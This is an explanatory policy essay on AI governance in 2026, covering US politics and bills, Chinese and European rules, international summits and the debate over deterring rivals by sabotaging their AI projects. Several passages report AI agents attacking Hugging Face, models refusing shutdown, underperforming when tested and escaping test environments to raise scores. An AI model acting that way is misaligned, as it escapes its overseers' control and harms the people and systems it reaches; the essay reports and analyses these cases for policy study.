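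The effect of the donations is harder to judge. Musk, Andreessen and Brockman were among the largest political donors of the campaign, and all had access, yet they did not all get what they wanted. Musk's case is the most useful because he took different positions while his wealth and access stayed much the same. Trump sided with him in May, when he opposed a voluntary review, but refused in September, when he backed Amodei's call to slow down. Trump followed the advice that agreed with his dislike of regulation and his belief in a race with China.

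### Companies that ask for oversight

Commercial interests alone do not seem to explain AI policy, because not all AI companies resisted oversight. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the 90-day version of the executive order, while the heads of Meta and xAI fought it.

Each side's position can be linked to a commercial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving their best hacking models to a few trusted organisations before anyone else, so government access would have delayed them little. A company trying to catch up had more to lose from a delay. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 in 2025 is harder to explain this way, because the law adds duties and possible fines, and the company's public safety warnings had already made it enemies in the White House. But Anthropic published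 much of what SB 53 requires before the law existed, so a rule that made its competitors do the same added little to its own burden. These cases show that sincere belief and commercial advantage can favour the same policy, but not which mattered more.

Politicians provide a clearer test, because some acted against their obvious interests. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" when an election was weeks away and most polled voters favoured a pause, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Semafor's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. A president who cared mainly about votes would probably have offered more than a voluntary accord. Fiefia also had little to gain from fighting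 a White House held by his own party.

Interests explain fairly well who lobbied and what they asked for. Beliefs better explain whose requests succeeded and why some Republicans defended state laws. The two can't be separated completely, because the investors Trump talks to may have shaped some of his beliefs about AI. He was ready to sign the 90-day order until they called him.

### After the midterms

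Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ending a filibuster, the usual way to block a bill in the Senate, takes 60 votes, so they need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Afterwards he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

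The election did not change the executive orders, the Accord or the task force, but it gives Democrats the power to demand documents about the voluntary model reviews and call executives to testify. They can also try to use spending bills to deny the Justice Department funds for suing states, and Trump could not veto that provision without vetoing the whole bill. Before taking over, leading House Democrats asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026).

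Democrats have not agreed on an AI law. Representatives Yassamin Ansari and Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the commerce committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Other Democrats would license AI companies much as the government licenses banks. A select committee on AI might combine these plans, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against creating one because it would take subjects away from their committees.

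Bills with Republican sponsors have better prospects. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a means of shutting them down, and would let three senior officials step in if a system was causing harm. Bill Gates objects that AI can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and would rather require monitoring. The July attack supports his case for monitoring, though not his objection to the switch, because OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents had done. The Stop Rogue AI Act, also bipartisan, addresses monitoring more directly by having a federal agency write standards for tracking agents and identifying who runs them. The law firm Jones Walker thinks it may advance because it treats agents as an ordinary computer security problem, so legislators don't have to settle whether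 AI could escape human control.

The fight over state laws has changed most. In June the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act of July covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the act so that it would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She also proposed adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

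A federal floor would deny the industry most of what it wanted from a federal law, because states like California could still set stricter rules and companies would have to follow both the federal rule and a patchwork of state ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the companies' trade group, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country has a "harmonized national approach". On the same panel, Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. This would give companies a single standard in practice, because states would have little reason to go further, but Trump has promised to veto a strict national law of this kind. Until someone gives way, companies' legal duties on catastrophic risk will come from the laws of California and New York.

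## China, Europe and other governments

Chinese AI companies have had binding national rules since August 2023, when measures on generative AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took effect. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of swaying public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values". According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese companies delayed their launches for months while the CAC finished the rules. So the government is willing to hold back products, at least when it worries about what they might tell people. But the measures exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model still inside a laboratory.

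The American camps have rough counterparts in China, though they argue within a one-party state that wants AI to be widely used and firmly controlled. In Europe, the main dispute is between people who want to protect citizens from AI systems and people who fear that AI regulation is ruining European industry.

### Development and security

Chinese documents on AI usually pair "development" with *anquan*, a word that covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee TC260 wrote under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, gives the two equal weight. The same sentence calls innovation the "first priority" and makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. Officials who want faster deployment and officials who want more testing can therefore both quote it in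 support.

China's numerical targets for AI concern development. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in fields from factories to public services. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports a claim that adoption in major Chinese industries already exceeds 80 percent. That figure may count any company that uses a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about productivity, but it does show that Chinese officials choose to measure adoption. They seem to share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the gains from a technology come when people across the economy use it.

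The safety documents have become more specific about loss of control. CNA reports that the first framework, in 2024, said nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for power. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. The 2026 version says some models have already refused to shut down, deliberately done worse when they noticed a test, or broken out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. The last example closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control.

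The framework isn't law, but rules that three government bodies issued in May 2026 require developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told CNA the standard would be the first in the world.

A Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning about AI risk"), finds that the framework covers the catastrophes Americans worry about and adds many others, including threats to state ideology and cultural diversity. The framework also lists foreign export controls among the risks inherent in AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. The American and Chinese governments could therefore both promise to reduce AI risk but disagree about whether chip controls reduce that risk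 or are themselves a risk.

### Scientists, ministries and strategists

Several prominent Chinese scientists share the safety camp's main fear. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, met Bengio and other foreign researchers in Beijing in March 2024. They proposed "red lines" for AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

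It is hard to tell how much influence these scientists have. Official frameworks now use much of their language, but China has nothing like the American campaigns for a ban. Nor has it made a proposal like Amodei's to put independent monitors inside companies. CNA finds that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable. Tse says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

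Companies and economic ministries want AI widely used, and Xi Jinping has made open-source AI part of foreign policy. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with 29 members, the day before. Business Standard's *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* interprets the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure supplies of AI and critical minerals.

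In the same speech Xi said AI must always remain under human control and called for early-warning and emergency systems. The two policies partly conflict. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open-source model and that nobody can patch every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't inspect the rules their makers build into them.

Strategists in China worry most about the United States. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued that China should build its own Mythos, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Like American hawks, they treat the other country's best models as a reason to build or guard their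 own.

American accelerationism has no obvious counterpart in the Chinese debate. Many people in China want to build AI quickly, but few argue in public that the state should not interfere.

### Beijing's answer to the call for a slowdown

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. The next day the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September another state newspaper, China Daily, compared the American chief executives to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)).

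These replies are weaker evidence that China would refuse a slowdown than they appear, because Amodei had asked for more than a slowdown. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) notes that his essay also warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead and called for continued limits on selling China advanced chips. A few days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" extraction of capabilities from American models. Chinese officials had reason to suspect containment, because the essay openly proposed keeping America's edge. Guo did not address whether they would also refuse a slowdown that applied equally to both countries.

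Guo took a different tone on Tuesday, saying in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) that rapid progress makes it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI getting out of control. He added that no country or company can find a solution alone, and pointed to the new safety framework that officials had released the day before. Beijing evidently accepts much of Amodei's account of the problem but rejects a solution that American companies would design.

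### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI. The American argument for racing depends on China trying to build superintelligence before anyone else, and a government can want to lead in AI without trying to do that. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

China's stated goals support them. The AI Plus targets are based on the number of users, and Xi compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies by spreading through them. But a government would not announce a secret programme, so official silence is weak evidence that none exists.

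**Chinese companies' aims** are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long said he is pursuing AGI. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was artificial superintelligence. Wu also sells cloud computing, so his forecast deserves the same skepticism as those of American executives who want customers and subsidies. Still, the Chinese state can redirect a private company more easily than Washington can, and these companies could form the basis of a national project.

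China's spending on AI is harder to interpret. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, but private investment in AI in 2024 was far smaller in China than in the United States. That comparison leaves out state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits, so the gap in total spending is probably smaller.

A shortage of **chips** limits what China can do. It has far less computing capacity than the United States, so it might concentrate on wide use of AI simply because it can't win a race to the frontier. Its decisions about which chips to buy are better evidence of what its officials expect. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. Officials who expected superintelligence within a few years would probably have let companies buy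 every chip on offer. They chose to protect China's own chip industry, which makes more sense if they expect a contest lasting decades, though they may also have feared hidden weaknesses in the American chips.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. That has become less true of China. In The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, three unnamed people describe meetings in the summer of 2026 between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open and unreleased ones, and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. They had not decided whether to impose these measures. In April, China had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus,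 an AI start-up with Chinese founders, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*.

A government might take these steps to win a race to superintelligence, but it might also take them to protect a valuable industry or respond to similar American measures, such as the June ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's strongest models. The evidence better supports the view that the Chinese state is competing hard to build up its industry and become independent of American technology, while a few Chinese companies pursue AGI as fast as their chips allow. The public evidence does not show that the state itself has committed to superintelligence.

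That should not completely reassure hawks, because China is only months behind and could change course quickly. The best test would be how Beijing uses its scarce computing power. If it pooled rival companies' chips in a single state training project, and those companies stopped releasing their best weights, it would be hard to deny that China was racing. If chips became plentiful and the state still spread them among factories and hospitals, the shortage could no longer explain its restraint, and the case for an American race would be much weaker.

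### Europe delays its own rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and heavily regulates "high-risk" ones, including hiring, credit and policing. Companies must document these systems, manage their risks and keep people in charge. These rules address the reformers' concerns, and legislators had drafted most of them before ChatGPT appeared.

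Legislators later added a chapter to the EU's AI Act that the safety camp wanted, covering general-purpose models. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models in this category must test for dangers and reduce them, and the code of practice that accompanies the law lists loss of control among those dangers. While the law was being negotiated in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with self-regulation, after lobbying by European start-ups such as the French company Mistral.

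That attempt failed, but the argument about competitiveness kept gaining support. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because its rules burdened young technology companies. In February 2025, within days of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm from AI. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed its own delay.

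The result was the Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act. The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the law postponed the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The Commission mainly justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This is a sensible reason whatever one thinks about competition, because companies can't follow unfinished standards. But the Commission could have published interim guidance and kept the date, and the political pressure helps to explain why it didn't.

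Few of the European executives who asked for relief shared Andreessen's hopes for a universal problem solver. They feared losing business, a concern that does not depend on any view about superintelligence. The delay mainly affected protections against existing harms, while the duties on the most capable models remained largely in place. So the reformers, whose project the law had originally been, lost more in Europe than the safety camp did.

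### Britain, India and South Korea

Britain has expertise in frontier AI but little power over it. In 2023 the Conservative government founded the first state AI safety institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers delayed the bill in 2025, and Parliament still has not passed one. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security instead of bias.

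Chinese laboratories, like American ones, evidently have problems controlling their models. The institute also studies Chinese models, and in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of one of its test environments, according to researchers cited by CNA.

India worries more about access to advanced technology and powerful models. The Daily Jagran (2026) describes the country as one of the world's largest users of AI but short of both. In 2024 the government gave its IndiaAI Mission 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for computing capacity, data, start-ups, skills and safe AI. India prefers flexible rules that suit local needs over strict international ones.

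BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, held a summit in New Delhi in September. There, Xi proposed a BRICS open-source AI community to countries in this position, according to The Tribune's *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns*. Cheap Chinese models might help Indian companies, but they would also make India depend on a neighbour with which it has a border dispute.

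Like the European law, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates AI by its use. It singles out ten areas, including health care, nuclear power and hiring. OhmyNews reports only about ten requests for a ruling on whether a system falls within these areas, and doubts that such a law can handle AI agents that move between them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government also began the main series of international AI summits. Each host chose a new name for the summit, and only the first name included the word "safety".

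| Summit | Name | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised a potential for catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promised to set limits for severe risks and publish their safety plans |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
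| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | An agenda centred on development and access, with safety as one of seven themes |

The Bletchley summit's main achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the danger, though the declaration required nothing of them. In Seoul, AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), went further. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits, but each company chose its own limits and nobody could enforce the promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

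The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and paid too little attention to national security. Safety would probably have taken up a smaller share of the agenda even without a new American president. Most of the countries that joined the summits after Bletchley have no frontier laboratory, so their governments had more reason to ask about jobs, languages and computing power than about AI systems they could not build.

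Safety remained part of the experts' work. The governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report under Bengio's direction, and the group that wrote it has continued to publish. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI. It also created a yearly dialogue for all governments, with the first due in Geneva in July 2026. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules, and both exclude military uses. The United States opposed the panel's appointment.

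Calls for a slowdown in September 2026 drew attention to the danger again, but Trump did not change his position. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies that Xi chaired in Shenzhen, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management but that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran.

China calls the United Nations the main channel for governing AI. Developing countries have a majority there, and many of them welcome China's offers of training and open models. This gives the United States a reason to distrust the UN regardless of whether AI is dangerous. The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, and direct talks between them are more likely to produce an agreement on limits than talks at the UN.

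## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that expects a rival to race can race too, hold back, or try to stop the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), bases a theory of deterrence on the third option. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The paper came out in March, less than two months after Wang's advertisement about "the AI War".

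The strategy has three parts: competitiveness, nonproliferation and deterrence. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Nonproliferation deals with terrorists and other rogue actors, and deterrence with rival states. This version of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

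*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three alternatives to deterrence. It argues that leaving companies alone would let dangerous AI spread. It argues that a moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that others were complying. It also argues that China would see an American attempt to build a monopoly, through a program like the Manhattan Project-style effort the U.S.-China Commission recommended, and that the attempt would invite attack.

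### How the threat is supposed to work

A state that races towards superintelligence may dominate all others if it keeps control of the result, and everyone may die if it loses control. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that understands this should decide not to start.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder of attacks. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know what its rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with training data or hackers disrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the state can launch an open cyberattack, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. The next rung is missile strikes on data centres, which the paper says would probably be unnecessary. The highest rung is threatening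 targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier data centres cost billions and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also say that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and so need no new doctrine to begin.

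*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default, and gives three precedents: Allied raids on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage weapons programmes they fear, but are weak precedents for deterring China or the United States. Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its arsenal anyway.

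"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that MAIM is unlikely to stay stable unless governments work to maintain it. It proposes that states tell each other which projects would provoke an attack and how they would respond. It recommends building data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill few people, and not hardening AI projects so much that only a missile could stop them. It also calls for inspections, eventually with the help of AI, to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots.

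Leaving projects open to attack is hard to reconcile with nonproliferation. If Chinese hackers can sabotage a laboratory, they or a criminal gang can probably also steal its model weights.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What each side observes | Missiles, soon after launch | Data centres and chip purchases, but not reliably what the machines are doing |
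| What triggers a response | An attack | A rival's research, before it has harmed anyone |
| How sure the response is | Nearly certain, because enough weapons survive a first strike | Uncertain, because sabotage may fail or only cause a delay |
| What can follow a mistake | The destruction of both countries | A damaged data centre, then whatever the victim does in return |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four: a clear red line, visible attacks, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They have doubts about the other three: the ability to retaliate after being attacked, retaliation that would succeed, and a weapon that stays under its owner's control.

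Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it can become a weapon. MAIM therefore doesn't need a second-strike force that can survive an attack, and the racer doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project, because it loses the project either way. They also ask less of MAIM than people ask of nuclear deterrence, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can build an arrangement they can verify.

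This only partly answers the objection about attribution. A state whose data centre has burned down will want to retaliate, and it may choose the wrong country. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. The culprit might not be a government. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken a testing accident for sabotage.

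Michael Mazarr of RAND raises a deeper objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. The milder steps on the escalation ladder are also easier to use than a nuclear weapon. A government is more likely to launch a cyberattack by mistake than a missile, because the consequences of a cyberattack are far less terrible.

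### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that it was unclear whether the paper was forecasting MAIM or recommending it. Delaney later separated the two in an essay for IAPS, using an example in which America leads and China threatens. He reduces the argument to three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.
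2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If China does that, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The conclusion is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, and that both countries should want this outcome because the safest likely path is for them to advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other.

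Delaney gives the first claim about a 70 percent chance of being true, and each of the other two about 60 percent if the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives the descriptive conclusion about a 25 percent chance. The same figures also imply, though he does not point this out, about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but anyone who finds them roughly right should take the possibility that MAIM fails nearly as seriously as the possibility that it succeeds.

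The claims also affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and the United States may choose not to race, or at least not visibly, if it expects to back down. Delaney thinks China might also agree to limit its development, which would make a settlement easier for Washington to accept. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would have much more reason to escalate.

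Accepting the normative conclusion requires further value judgments. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks a nuclear war would be nearly as bad as extinction will not. Delaney adds that people differ over how much they mind sharing the future with the Chinese government.

### What would count as crossing the line?

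Hendrycks's main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI assists people, so Anthropic's present use of Claude to write most of its code would not qualify.

Critics call this problem "salami slicing" because AI takes over research a little at a time and no single step looks worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, adds that fully automated research comes so late that a state waiting for it may have little time left to notice, decide and attack. General progress also creates dangerous abilities unintentionally, because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research.

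Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

The example of the power grid works at least as well against deterrence by sabotage as for it. If vague threats of retaliation protect the grid, they may also protect data centres from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI.

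Detecting that a rival has crossed the line is also hard. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that counting chips and data centres will miss progress in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data. DeepSeek's cheaply built R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to understate its progress.

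Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, points out that one country can run a data centre in another, and that the same chips can serve customers or train a weapon. A government with a complete map of the world's chips would therefore still be unsure who was using them and for what.

Even intelligence analysts who judge 90 percent of training runs correctly could raise mostly false alarms if few runs are bids for dominance. Suppose, for illustration, that one very large training run in 20 is such a bid, and that analysts recognise 90 percent of the bids but also flag 10 percent of harmless runs. Of every 1,000 runs, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so only 32 percent of flagged runs would be real bids.

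Inspections could improve those odds, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't get inspectors in by threatening to attack when a rival crosses a line that only inspectors could see. It would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, and most governments would treat that as blackmail. This is less of a problem if both sides fear a recursion and want inspections anyway, but then the threat plays a smaller part in getting them to agree.

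### Sabotage may only delay

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's response to the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) asked why the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its AI programme, as does a state that carries on and is attacked. If the two losses are equal, any chance of keeping the programme makes racing the better choice.

Sabotage may not destroy the programme. MIRI notes that developers monitor training runs closely and can restore the last good copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Mazarr says the United States and China would each have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland, and that neither could do so without nuclear weapons. Spreading training across many smaller sites would add more targets.

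Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises on superintelligence, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. This slowed both sides, but neither stopped developing AI. He admits the sample is small, and players in a game don't risk their own cities. The result still suggests an outcome between deterrence and war, in which countries routinely sabotage each other's AI research while continuing their own.

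Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even if a rival never gives up, because the rival must spend money on protection and has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. If it hardens its data centres and refuses to talk, others at least learn what it intends. They doubt that a state facing a response from other states would race regardless of the consequences. But a threat that makes racing harder is much weaker than one that prevents superintelligence from being built, and the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests the stronger kind.

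A state may have to threaten more than a rival's AI project to deter a rival that is determined to race. That would turn deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an act fail, into deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that even success would not be worth it. Abecassis considers punishment far more dangerous here. He would prefer to set the limit earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Those activities are easier to detect and stop, but such an early limit would also give up many of the benefits of AI.

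### From sabotage to war

RAND's 2025 commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side is so anxious that it misreads the other's actions and attacks. Arnold argues that this could happen even if neither side wants a fight, because each government expects its rival to attack once the rival believes superintelligence is close, and concludes that it should attack first. Brundage adds that the Cold War powers had years to develop their doctrines and open channels of communication, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

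Hendrycks and Khoja say that such complaints are about races to superintelligence, not about MAIM. They argue that states would have the same fears and weapons without it, and that agreed steps on the ladder would at least give them chances to stop. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger of a race, but it is less convincing about the doctrine's own effects. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and they want governments to become more willing to accept sabotage in self-defence. If governments do, a nervous leader will have one less reason to hold off from sabotaging a rival.

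Defences against sabotage could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, the only threat left is a missile strike. A state that could once have sent a warning through a cyberattack would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing its rival.

Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility that the United States could harden its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without agreed rules. It would preserve the chance of an American victory, which MAIM is designed to prevent.

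RAND researchers have since developed strategies that rely on resilience. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in research, and disperses and hardens its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes protecting the American AI industry and preparing the armed forces for an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller aim to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

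Mazarr wants to harden the same data centres that Hendrycks wants to leave exposed, and which approach is better depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, with abilities improving at different speeds in different fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, leaving data centres exposed invites attack for no good reason. If recursive self-improvement produces a sudden leap, dispersing and hardening data centres will make it very difficult to stop, and promising not to attack will look like agreeing to accept defeat.

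### Who would make the threat, and who would believe it

A threat to risk war over a training run is credible only if the leaders making it think superintelligence is both near and decisive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. This result fits the theory, though a real president might act differently.

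A leader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread slowly would not risk a war to prevent an advantage that may take decades to appear, and a rival who knew this would ignore the threat of sabotage. China's policy suggests that its leaders may hold a similar view. Its targets measure adoption, and Mazarr says most reports on Chinese officials find that they do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. The claim that MAIM already exists is therefore weakest for China, the country that matters most to the claim.

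American leaders could change that. When Trump says that whoever wins with AI wins, he tells China that second place means defeat, which is Delaney's first claim. A programme promoted this way invites sabotage more than a quiet one of the same size would. Such talk may also signal resolve to retaliate, as accelerationists might answer, but a rival that believes it faces subjugation has less to lose from retaliation.

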